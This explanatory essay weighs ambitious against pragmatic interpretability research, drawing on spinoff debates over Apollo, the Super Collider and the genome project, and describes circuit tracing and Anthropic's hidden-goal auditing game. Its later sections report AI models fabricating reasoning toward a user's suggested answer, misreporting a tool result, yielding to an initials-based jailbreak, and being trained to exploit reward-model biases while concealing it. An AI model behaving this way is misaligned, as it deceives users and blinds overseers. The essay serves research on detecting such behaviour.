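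The two companies have moved in the same direction for partly opposite reasons. DeepMind's team was impressed by how much it could learn with methods that don't look inside models, while Anthropic's team fears those methods will get worse. If Gemini had not written down its confusion about the shutdown, the researchers would have had to find the hypothesis some other way. Anthropic's reasons make white-box tools seem more necessary than DeepMind's essay did, but they are not an argument for full reverse engineering. A team that expects to need working monitors within 18 months has good reason to build them directly.

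### Curiosity first, tasks later

As Nanda described them in 2025, Lindsey's methods differed from DeepMind's in an important way. Lindsey's team of five would take an interesting question or behaviour and try whatever came to mind until they understood it. They found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

The steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. In another project, Christina Lu and others asked what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. They thought of practical tests only after that, such as whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. If they had insisted on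 a proxy task at the start, the project might have gone nowhere.

This looks like a counterexample to the two-week limit. The DeepMind researchers admire the work but think few people could copy it. They point out that Lindsey's team has excellent judgement about what to pursue and is often among the first to study a new model, when there is still plenty to find. Someone studying an older model that hundreds of people have already examined is more likely to waste the two months.

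### The pragmatic trap

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against judging the same work both by what it teaches people about a model and by how well it performs on a safety task. A method may reduce deception without revealing anything about its cause, and a real discovery may not help researchers beat a simple baseline. The post predicts that performance will take priority because it is easier to see. Researchers would then take on the extra difficulty of working with a model's internals without being free to pursue understanding for its own sake. The post recommends that they commit to one aim or the other.

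The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The inventors acknowledge that nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation, and that the first model may describe things that are not there. The post concludes that the method fails as a way of understanding models and may fail as a safety tool. The second conclusion seems too strong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used the autoencoder and confirmed its findings by independent methods.

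DeepMind's essay had already answered part of the objection. Nanda asks for comparisons with baselines mainly when a project offers a new method. A project that offers an explanation can pass by yielding a surprising prediction that turns out to be right, even if an easier method could do the same job. Gao's circuit for counting brackets meets this standard because it led to the correct prediction that models would misread long lists.

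The answer is weaker in practice. The DeepMind team holds work on small or artificial models to a higher standard and asks for a convincing link to safety, which would be hard to show for the bracket circuit. A lab that followed this advice closely would probably approve few projects like Gao's. That is a problem only if such projects have uses nobody can yet foresee. The team grants that they might, but argues that curiosity-driven research is already more common than its value justifies because so many researchers enjoy it.

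### What the tools are for

Even a very good safety tool helps only if somebody acts on its results. Richard Ngo worries that pragmatic interpretability will shift from making AI systems safer to producing evidence that they are unsafe. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help engineers find and fix a flaw, but it could also end up as a way to persuade politicians and company leaders that the flaw exists. Ngo considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety work but thinks too many researchers have stopped trying to solve the underlying problem.

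Rohin Shah replies that much of this work could still solve the problem. He gives better human oversight and research on how models reason as further examples alongside monitoring. Another participant does not expect anything to "solve" alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but thinks incremental work could still greatly reduce the risk.

The essay answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether the team is giving up. The team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering, but it still aims to make AGI go well, and it thinks this is possible without anyone fully understanding the systems involved.

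## How spinoffs have been counted in other large research programmes

Scientists defended expensive research by citing its spinoffs long before anyone tried to reverse-engineer a neural network. Critics soon pointed out that a useful by-product is a good reason to fund a programme only if people could not have had it sooner or more cheaply without the programme.

US government spending on research and development grew from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. The physicist Alvin Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, argued that governments would eventually have to choose between whole fields of science. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought specialists could judge whether their field was ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers were competent. But specialists nearly always want more money for their own field, so he proposed three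 further criteria that outsiders should help to apply:

- technological merit, or whether the research serves a practical goal worth having
- scientific merit, or how much it illuminates neighbouring fields
- social merit, or how much it contributes to human welfare and values

Weinberg accepted that research sometimes has indirect benefits, or "fallout". The laser, for example, became useful only after physicists had discovered the principle behind it. But he considered such cases exceptions, and thought that waiting for fallout from an entirely different field was a "rather overrated" way to solve a technological problem. He gave high-energy physics low marks for usefulness, although it had contributed to very fast electronics. He worried less about how much money it cost than about the brilliant people it kept from other work. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran the European physics laboratory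 CERN, replied in *Two Open Letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964). He agreed that the field's technological merit was low, but defended it for its insight into matter.

Weinberg himself raised the objection that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. When Edward Purcell and Felix Bloch discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. He answered that society should support small-scale science even if it has no visible use, and should make hard choices only between programmes that need a serious share of its resources. If useful discoveries are unpredictable, that is at least as good a reason to fund many cheap projects as to fund one expensive one.

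### Apollo

In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4% of federal spending. The Moon landing achieved the goal that had justified this spending, and The American Scholar's *The NASA You Never Hear About* describes the agency as still looking for another. Everyday products are one possible justification, but people often credit NASA with products it didn't invent. According to the American Institute of Physics, Velcro is a Swiss invention from the 1940s, Teflon dates from 1938, and shops sold the powdered drink Tang years before it became associated with astronauts.

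The institute counts cordless vacuum cleaners and cordless medical instruments among Apollo's spinoffs. If manufacturers would have developed cordless tools a few years later without the programme, its counterfactual value was only that the tools arrived a few years earlier.

A list of products cannot settle whether the spending paid off, so the economists Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, measured its effect on American manufacturing. Their main difficulty was that NASA gave contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway. They dealt with this in three steps:

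1. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that going into space required, so that the list did not depend on NASA's own choices.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 to find out which industries in which counties already specialised in those technologies.
3. They compared how these industries and others grew before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

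Industries that received the money grew by 35–50% relative to others, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). The economists found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and little sign that firms became more productive. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. The typical figure for general government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

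The figure is uncertain. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put the effect at $1.60 per dollar, which they considered similar to the effect of ordinary government spending. But neither version found the extra return that people expect from research. Kantor and Whalley also warn in the draft that their method could miss some technological benefits, because it leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, and any effects abroad or outside manufacturing.

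Kantor explains that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development. Whalley concludes that people should judge such a mission by how much they value completing it, which weakens the case for justifying an unfinished mission by its spinoffs.

Interpretability is more like basic science than building a rocket, so the result may not apply to it. Other kinds of public research do seem to have high returns. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studies changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War and estimates returns of 140–210% on non-defence research. But a high average return doesn't help a funder choose between programmes, because direct work on a practical problem is also research.

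### The Super Collider and the case for funding spinoffs directly

American physicists made some of their boldest spinoff claims for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for Texas. In 1987 the Department of Energy expected it to cost $4.4 billion. By 1992 the official estimate was $8.25 billion, and an independent estimate from within the department was $11.8 billion.

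Particle physicists had traditionally justified their accelerators by the search for nature's basic laws. The historian Joseph Martin describes in *Fundamental Disputations* how some of them added spinoffs to their case when Congress demanded a return on its investment. In 1989 Roy Schwitters, director of the Superconducting Super Collider, told a Senate subcommittee that the demands of accelerator engineering had benefited computing, superconducting magnets, semiconductor devices and medical imaging. Other supporters disliked this approach, including the Nobel laureate Leon Lederman, who told senators in 1992, "We do not build it for the spin-offs."

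Senator Dale Bumpers made the critics' argument that year in a Christian Science Monitor article, *Can the US Afford the Super Collider?* He wrote that every promised spinoff could be had at a fraction of the collider's cost "by funding the spinoff applications directly". Most of a collider's budget pays for things that only a collider needs, such as a very long tunnel. If the public wants better medical scanners, it can pay engineers to improve them, and nearly all the money will go towards scanners. If a by-product isn't worth paying for directly, it is hardly a reason to build a collider. Supporters therefore have to justify the machine by its physics, and Bumpers thought other scientific needs were more pressing.

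Supporters could answer that some by-products can't be commissioned directly because nobody has thought of them yet. *The Temptation of Spinoffs* (2023), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, accepts that such by-products exist but doubts that they help the case for funding. It argues that spinoffs tend to be either things people could have found cheaply without a space programme or big but extremely unpredictable advances, like the Web. A funder has little reason to pay extra for the first kind and can't plan on getting the second.

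The most bitter dispute was over credit for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which some of the collider's supporters attributed to accelerators. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in solid-state physics, testified against the collider. Peter Woit's blog post *Anderson 90th* quotes Anderson's recollection of leaving a hearing behind the particle physicist Steven Weinberg and watching a senator thank Weinberg effusively for his role in developing MRI. Anderson and close friends had done most of the basic research behind the superconducting magnets in MRI scanners.

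A reader of the post quotes another physicist, Nicolaas Bloembergen, who told an official at Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory, that MRI would be doing just as well if Fermilab had never existed. This is the right kind of claim to argue about because it concerns what would have happened without Fermilab, but it may be slightly too strong. Another reader replies that particle physics did make a few contributions to MRI, and that denying this is as ignorant as giving particle physics all the credit.

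Anderson did not want to spend the money on spinoffs either. He thought a field's funding should depend on what it contributed for its cost, including practical applications and ideas for other sciences, but he also complained about research with fixed deliverables and short-term goals. According to Martin, Anderson believed that unrestricted, exploratory solid-state physics would produce more useful results than the collider. He preferred many small projects led by curiosity to one huge project. In interpretability, that would look more like the open-ended investigations of Lindsey's team than like a complete reverse-engineering programme or a set of proxy tasks.

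Congress cancelled the collider in 1993, for reasons that included the end of the Cold War and pressure to reduce the deficit. Critics could not assume that the money would go to the work they preferred. Woit remembers having to tell mathematicians who feared for their own funding that cancellation would leave less money for science and no more for mathematics. Funding the spinoff instead is good advice only if somebody is willing to fund it.

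### What hard goals produce

The best reply to Bumpers is that very demanding projects create things that had no sponsor beforehand. They need better equipment than customers are asking for. They lead people to build instruments whose other uses become clear later, and they train people who take their skills elsewhere. Steven Weinberg made a similar argument in a 2012 essay, comparing the way big science stimulates invention to the way war does. Physics Today's *Steven Weinberg in the New York Review of Books* (2012) discusses the essay.

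One of his examples is synchrotron radiation. Electrons give off X-rays as magnets bend their path around a ring. For particle physicists this is mainly a loss of energy, but other scientists found the X-rays excellent for studying materials and biological molecules, and governments now build rings for that purpose. A biologist who wanted to see a protein's structure in 1950 would have had little reason to ask for a particle accelerator.

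Another of his examples is the Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, where physicists in many countries needed to share information. No agency had a budget for a worldwide web of documents, because nobody knew to ask for one. CERN may not deserve credit for the Web's full value, since somebody else might have built something similar a few years later, but getting the Web even a few years earlier was worth a great deal.

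Weinberg conceded that nobody can promise spinoffs in advance, but he thought some goals were more likely to produce them than others. In remarks published by The Space Review, he said that exploring space without astronauts requires advances in computing and robotics, which are also useful on Earth. Sending people requires technology for keeping them alive in space, which he thought had no other use. A difficult goal is therefore most likely to produce spinoffs when it requires solving problems that also hold back other things people want.

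By this standard, ambitious reverse engineering has an advantage over particle physics. Explaining a whole model requires working out what it represents and why it gave a particular answer, which safety auditors often want to know too. Alvin Weinberg's doubts about fallout applied mainly to help from an entirely different field. But the overlap also strengthens Bumpers's argument. Nobody could have commissioned the Web before it existed, whereas safety researchers already know they want to detect hidden goals and can pay people to work on that.

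Economists have tried to estimate the more predictable benefits of pursuing a hard goal. In *Forecasting the socio-economic impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) estimated the value of CERN's largest accelerator to several groups, including scientists, students and young researchers, and the firms that supplied it. They ran simulations covering 1993 to 2025, using a range of values for each uncertain quantity. They put the chance that benefits exceed costs at around 90%, with an expected surplus of about €2.9 billion. Florio and Giffoni (2022) later calculated a 94% chance of a positive result for an upgrade to the collider.

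These estimates do not rely on a lucky invention like the Web, because the 2016 study left out unpredictable applications. It also assigned no value to discoveries such as the Higgs boson. Forte told Symmetry, in *The value of basic research*, that the main goal "is priceless and therefore has no price attached". The collider may therefore have been worth its cost for its side effects alone, which is good evidence for the reply to Bumpers. But the study compares the collider's benefits only with its costs, not with the benefits of other research the same people and money could have supported, and other difficult projects also train students and challenge suppliers.

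### The Human Genome Project's rate of return

The estimate for the Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, was much higher. Battelle (2011), a research organisation, calculated that the project and related work had generated $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010. The federal government had invested $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, so Battelle reported a return of 141 to 1. Life Technologies, which sold DNA sequencing machines, sponsored the report. The Scientist's *The Payoff of Big Science* describes how President Obama cited the report and then proposed $100 million for a new project to study the brain, with the promise of similar returns.

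In 2013, Battelle raised its estimate of the Human Genome Project's economic output to about $965 billion. The Scientist's *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (2013) put the return at $178 for every public dollar, while The Day's *Human Genome Project paid off in $966 billion life sciences boom* (2013) put it at more than 60-fold. The two figures reflect the same output but different investment totals. The first implies an investment of about $5.4 billion, roughly the cost of the original project. Dividing the output by $14.5 billion, a wider total for federal investment, gives a return of about 67-fold. Including the later spending lowers the return by more than 60%.

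Even the wider total leaves out private money, and The Scientist reports that many analysts thought the study gave government too much credit for this reason. Other critics wanted to judge the project by its effect on health. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* reports that economists also questioned the 2011 estimate and its method. Battelle had used an input-output model, which traces how one industry's spending becomes sales and wages in others. Such a model measures the economic activity connected with genomics, but does not subtract what the same scientists, laboratories and investors would have produced by working on something else.

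The genome's 141 and Apollo's 0.3 are therefore not directly comparable. Kantor and Whalley tried to isolate the growth that NASA's money caused, while Battelle added up the activity of a whole industry. The genome project also reached its goal, and much of the later activity used the finished sequence. Its figure therefore reflects the return on a successful programme and is little guide to what an unfinished one would have been worth.

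### Comparing a long programme with direct work

A fair comparison has to separate the value of finishing from the value of spinoffs, and to count only spinoffs that people would otherwise have lacked. Let p be the chance that a long programme reaches its goal and V the value of reaching it. Let vᵢ be the value of a particular tool that the programme produces, and aᵢ the chance that the tool would have arrived in time anyway. The programme is then worth

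pV + Σ vᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

where Σ means "add up over all the tools". The alternative is worth D, the value of spending the same money directly on the practical problem. The long programme is the better choice if its total is greater than D.

Each tool's value counts only in proportion to 1 − a, where a is the chance that the tool would have existed without the programme. Velcro existed before NASA did, so a is 1 and it adds nothing to the value of Apollo, however useful it is. Bloembergen was in effect arguing that a is close to 1 for MRI and accelerators. For the Web, a may be high if we ask whether anything similar would exist by now, but low if we ask whether it would have existed by 1995.

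The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a programme's tools are worth 40 in total and three quarters of that value would have come anyway, which leaves 10. If direct work is worth 25 and finishing the programme would be worth 500, the two choices are equal when

500p + 10 = 25

which gives p = 3%. Without any spinoffs, the programme would need a 5% chance of success. The result depends heavily on how much of the tools' value would have come anyway:

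| Share of the tools' value that would have come anyway | Value left to credit to the programme | Chance of finishing needed to match direct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | None needed |
| Half | 20 | 1% |
| Three quarters | 10 | 3% |
| All | 0 | 5% |

Someone who credits the programme with the full 40 will conclude that it beats direct work even if it can never be finished. Bumpers accused the collider's supporters of this mistake. With the more careful figure of 10, spinoffs change the decision only for people who put the chance of success between 3% and 5%. Anyone who puts it at 10% should choose the long programme with or without spinoffs, and anyone who puts it at 1% should choose direct work.

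Some of the tools from direct work would also have been built without it, so D should leave them out. The formula also treats the choice as all or nothing. A funder placing one more researcher needs to know what that person would add, and the first few teams on a long programme may already have found its easiest spinoffs. This may explain DeepMind's view that full reverse engineering deserves to be one bet among several but not the default choice for newcomers.

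For ambitious reverse engineering, p and V are mostly guesswork. Nobody knows how to use ARC's results on tiny networks to estimate the chance of explaining a language model. The tools are easier to assess because many already exist. An auditor who finds a hidden goal with a sparse autoencoder might have found it just by questioning the model, so v should include only what the tool adds to cheaper methods. Researchers with no interest in a complete account might have built the same tool a year or two later, in which case a is high. The tool also has to work in time for developers to use it on the systems that worry them, which could mean within a very few years on Amodei's forecasts.

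## Attribution graphs and the steps behind a single answer

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, maps how one feature leads to another while a model produces a single answer, and draws these connections as an attribution graph. A sparse autoencoder can show only which features are active. Circuit tracing came out of Anthropic's ambitious interpretability programme, so its record in safety work is a good test of the spinoff argument.

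### A readable stand-in for the model

Influence between features is hard to trace because it passes through MLPs, whose neurons often have several meanings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

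If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, the strengths of the features at that layer are

fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

and the predicted output of the layer's MLP is

m̂ₖ = D₁ₖf₁ + D₂ₖf₂ + … + Dₖₖfₖ

Training sets the numbers in the matrices E and D. JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The training loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they replaced the small model's MLPs with transcoder features, its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly hard because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

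A stand-in that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term to make up the difference wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the stand-in produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may still reach that output in a different way.

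### From active features to a graph

Once attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the effect on t of one unit of s. The second quantity comes from the formula

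w(s→t) = Σ dₛₖ · Jₖeₜ

which adds up the layers k where s writes to the residual stream before t reads it. Here dₛₖ is the direction that s adds at layer k, and eₜ is the list of weights with which t reads the stream. The matrix Jₖ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry information from one to the other.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" could look like this:

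| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Dallas" (the shortcut) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If the "Austin" feature's threshold is 1, it is active with a strength of 4. Researchers can also predict from the table that multiplying the strength of "Texas" by −1 would change its edge from 2.0 to −2.0, reduce the total to zero, and switch off the "Austin" feature.

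Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and remove the least influential. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group related features by hand. In one graph, they combined three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter, D, mattered.

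Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a way to group features with less human labour, and *ADAG* (2026) used a language model to interpret the graph and check that interpretation.

### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model, so researchers have to check it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Haiku used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

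Some parts of these tests are less informative than they look. The researchers hold the layers before a chosen point at set values, so effects on features in those layers automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a path exists, but they are much weaker evidence that its weights are right.

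### Rhymes, sums and invented reasoning

The best-known result concerns a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph traced that word back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

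When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also make the line end in "green", but only by changing the features at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as the "like" that introduced a comparison with a rabbit.

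The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a later study by Hanna and Ameisen that set two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must represent the word before writing it, and the representation must affect what the model writes.

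Other graphs contradicted the model's account of its own work. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, which is a separate process from learning to do it.

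In a more worrying case, a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku could not calculate, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, and the graph showed that Haiku worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. In its written reasoning, Haiku presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

### How often a graph is informative

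Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their published examples are successes and therefore a biased sample.

Many failures result from fixing the attention patterns. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that the name came from earlier in the text. It omits the step in which the model looks for what followed "Aunt" last time. For a multiple-choice question, a graph can likewise show that the model copied the letter of the right option without showing how it identified that option as correct.

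Error terms cause other failures because nobody can interpret them or trace what produced them. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not tell what led to the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because people who attack models often write unusual prompts.

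Labels can be wrong too. The researchers made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from examples of ordinary text, and found them only because they could check every two-digit sum. Nobody can check a feature for deception or refusal as thoroughly. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits, because it would very likely miss important computations.

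### What safety work has used

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests, includes a clear case of an attribution graph changing researchers' minds. An automated audit found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user.

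The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and it attended more to that result than to the tool's output. But the features for deception became active after the model wrote the number, and two other methods also suggested that it recognised its report as false. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive anyone, but had internally represented its answer as misleading after writing it.

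The graph therefore changed the diagnosis. Anthropic mentions no change to training as a result, and none of the misaligned behaviour it found in the wider assessment affected its decision to release the model. A correct diagnosis is still useful, because a model relying too heavily on its own arithmetic needs a different remedy from deception.

Graphs can also suggest new tests. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which Haiku spelled out a dangerous word from the initials of other words, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence. The graph connected the refusal to features associated with new sentences. When the researchers then told the model not to use punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

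Other researchers use the shape of the graph to detect faulty reasoning or answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural signs of mistakes. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses graphs to look for written reasoning that does not match the computation. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer from retrieved documents. In that study, correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones, and a classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. Such detectors need to beat a probe trained on the same model's activations to justify the extra computation, since a probe does not require a graph for every answer.

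### The cost, and cheaper ways to the same conclusion

Most of the computing goes into training a cross-layer transcoder, before the first graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, this training takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would be about $600 and $11,500. Haiku's largest transcoder had six times as many features as the one for the 9-billion-parameter model and was trained on about five times as much text, so it probably cost far more.

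Researchers have to do this work only once for each model, and many no longer have to start from scratch. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs of popular open-weight models and a website for exploring them. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each graph still takes considerable time to read.

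For the cosine problem, anyone with access to the model could have learned from a much easier test not to trust Haiku's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new suggestion. On a similar problem that Haiku could solve, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The graph also showed how Haiku produced the false step, although the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

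A simpler method might also have solved the tool-result case. Researchers could have given the model problems too hard for it to solve before calling the tool. If the explanation from the graph is right, the model should report the tool's wrong answers more often on these problems. This experiment needs only new prompts, but researchers would have to think of the explanation before they could test it.

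A graph was more useful for the rhyme. Reading Haiku's output could not show when it chose the last word, and there was no written reasoning to consult. A probe at the line break could have tested whether the activations already contained the word, and a steering vector could have tested whether changing it affected the line. But the researchers expected improvisation and had no particular reason to look there until they saw the graph. (Anthropic has since found signs of the same plan by having a model describe the activation in words.)

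The model gave a wrong explanation when asked how it did arithmetic, but researchers could learn about its method without circuit tracing. Nikankin and colleagues had already studied neurons and found that language models add numbers using several rules of thumb at once. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed this and described how the rules feed into one another. In all these cases, the graph was mainly useful for suggesting what to test. Once researchers had a specific hypothesis, they could often do much of the remaining work with a new prompt, a probe or a steering vector.

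### Whether the recovered circuits are the real ones

Even as a source of hypotheses, a graph is useful only if it resembles what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same changes in the stand-in and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over subsequent layers.

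Researchers usually score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it, for example with signals from another prompt, and measuring how well the circuit preserves the model's output. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this score on pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for four language tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts.

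One reason is that replacing the outside signals gives the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. A circuit can score well because it works under these unusual conditions. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals for 100 selected wrong rankings, 96 of the rankings reversed. The choice of replacement also matters. The researchers made a separate set of circuits by altering a known one. On a task of comparing years, replacing outside signals with zeros led to wrong rankings for more than half of the pairs in this set.

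Their quality test has a similar limitation, because it also replaces outside signals with ones from other prompts. Two circuits can give the same answers by different methods, so the better circuit in a pair may not be the one the model uses.

Geng and colleagues did not test transcoder graphs, which avoid part of the problem. The graphs' error terms and fixed attention patterns keep each feature's surroundings as they were in the original model, but only for one prompt. The finding is more directly relevant to the circuits Gao's team found in sparse models, because that team also replaced everything outside a circuit with average values.

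Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features in transcoders and sparse autoencoders before and after a prompt was paraphrased. For transcoders in four small open models, their figures imply that about 15 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same, averaged across layers, when a synonym replaced one word, and about 9 to 14 when a language model rewrote the whole sentence. In one example, the main features changed from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

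Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2, one of the models tested, changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured directly how far a stand-in's output could differ from the original's. They used formal verification, which gives a mathematical guarantee for a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. In GPT-2, the possible error grew in later layers, and deliberate attacks did produce large errors there.

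Retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with this test in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive every paraphrase in the range. The researchers also had to check each layer separately, because the method cannot yet handle a whole language model.

These results make a graph weak evidence about how the model handles the same request worded differently, though they don't refute the graph for the exact prompt it describes, where the error terms correct the stand-in. An auditor would need to trace several wordings of a request and check whether the same steps appear in each.

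A transcoder can also become outdated when developers change the model. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a single fact in a model and kept using the old transcoder. One of their measures was the replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the answer that they could trace back to the prompt through features alone. On prompts about the edited fact, the score typically fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while on prompts about other facts it hardly changed. An average over many ordinary prompts could therefore miss the damage. Retraining the transcoder after every update would mean repeating the step that takes the most computing.

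## Finding hidden goals with features and with ordinary questioning

An attribution graph is most useful when an auditor already has a strange answer to explain. Auditors often start with less, perhaps only a model that behaves well in conversation but might have a hidden goal. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game to test whether people could find such a goal. Amodei gave this exercise as his main example of interpretability's practical use.

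### The auditing game

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them for a higher score even when this makes its answers worse. Marks's team deliberately gave a model that goal, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Marks's team first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for needless decimal places ("31.0 days"). Further training taught it to act on the biases and to hide this. Hiding was part of the goal because one of the supposed biases was a very low score for any answer that admitted the influence of flawed training.

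Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, as a developer's own auditors would, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as an outside auditor might, and did not find it.

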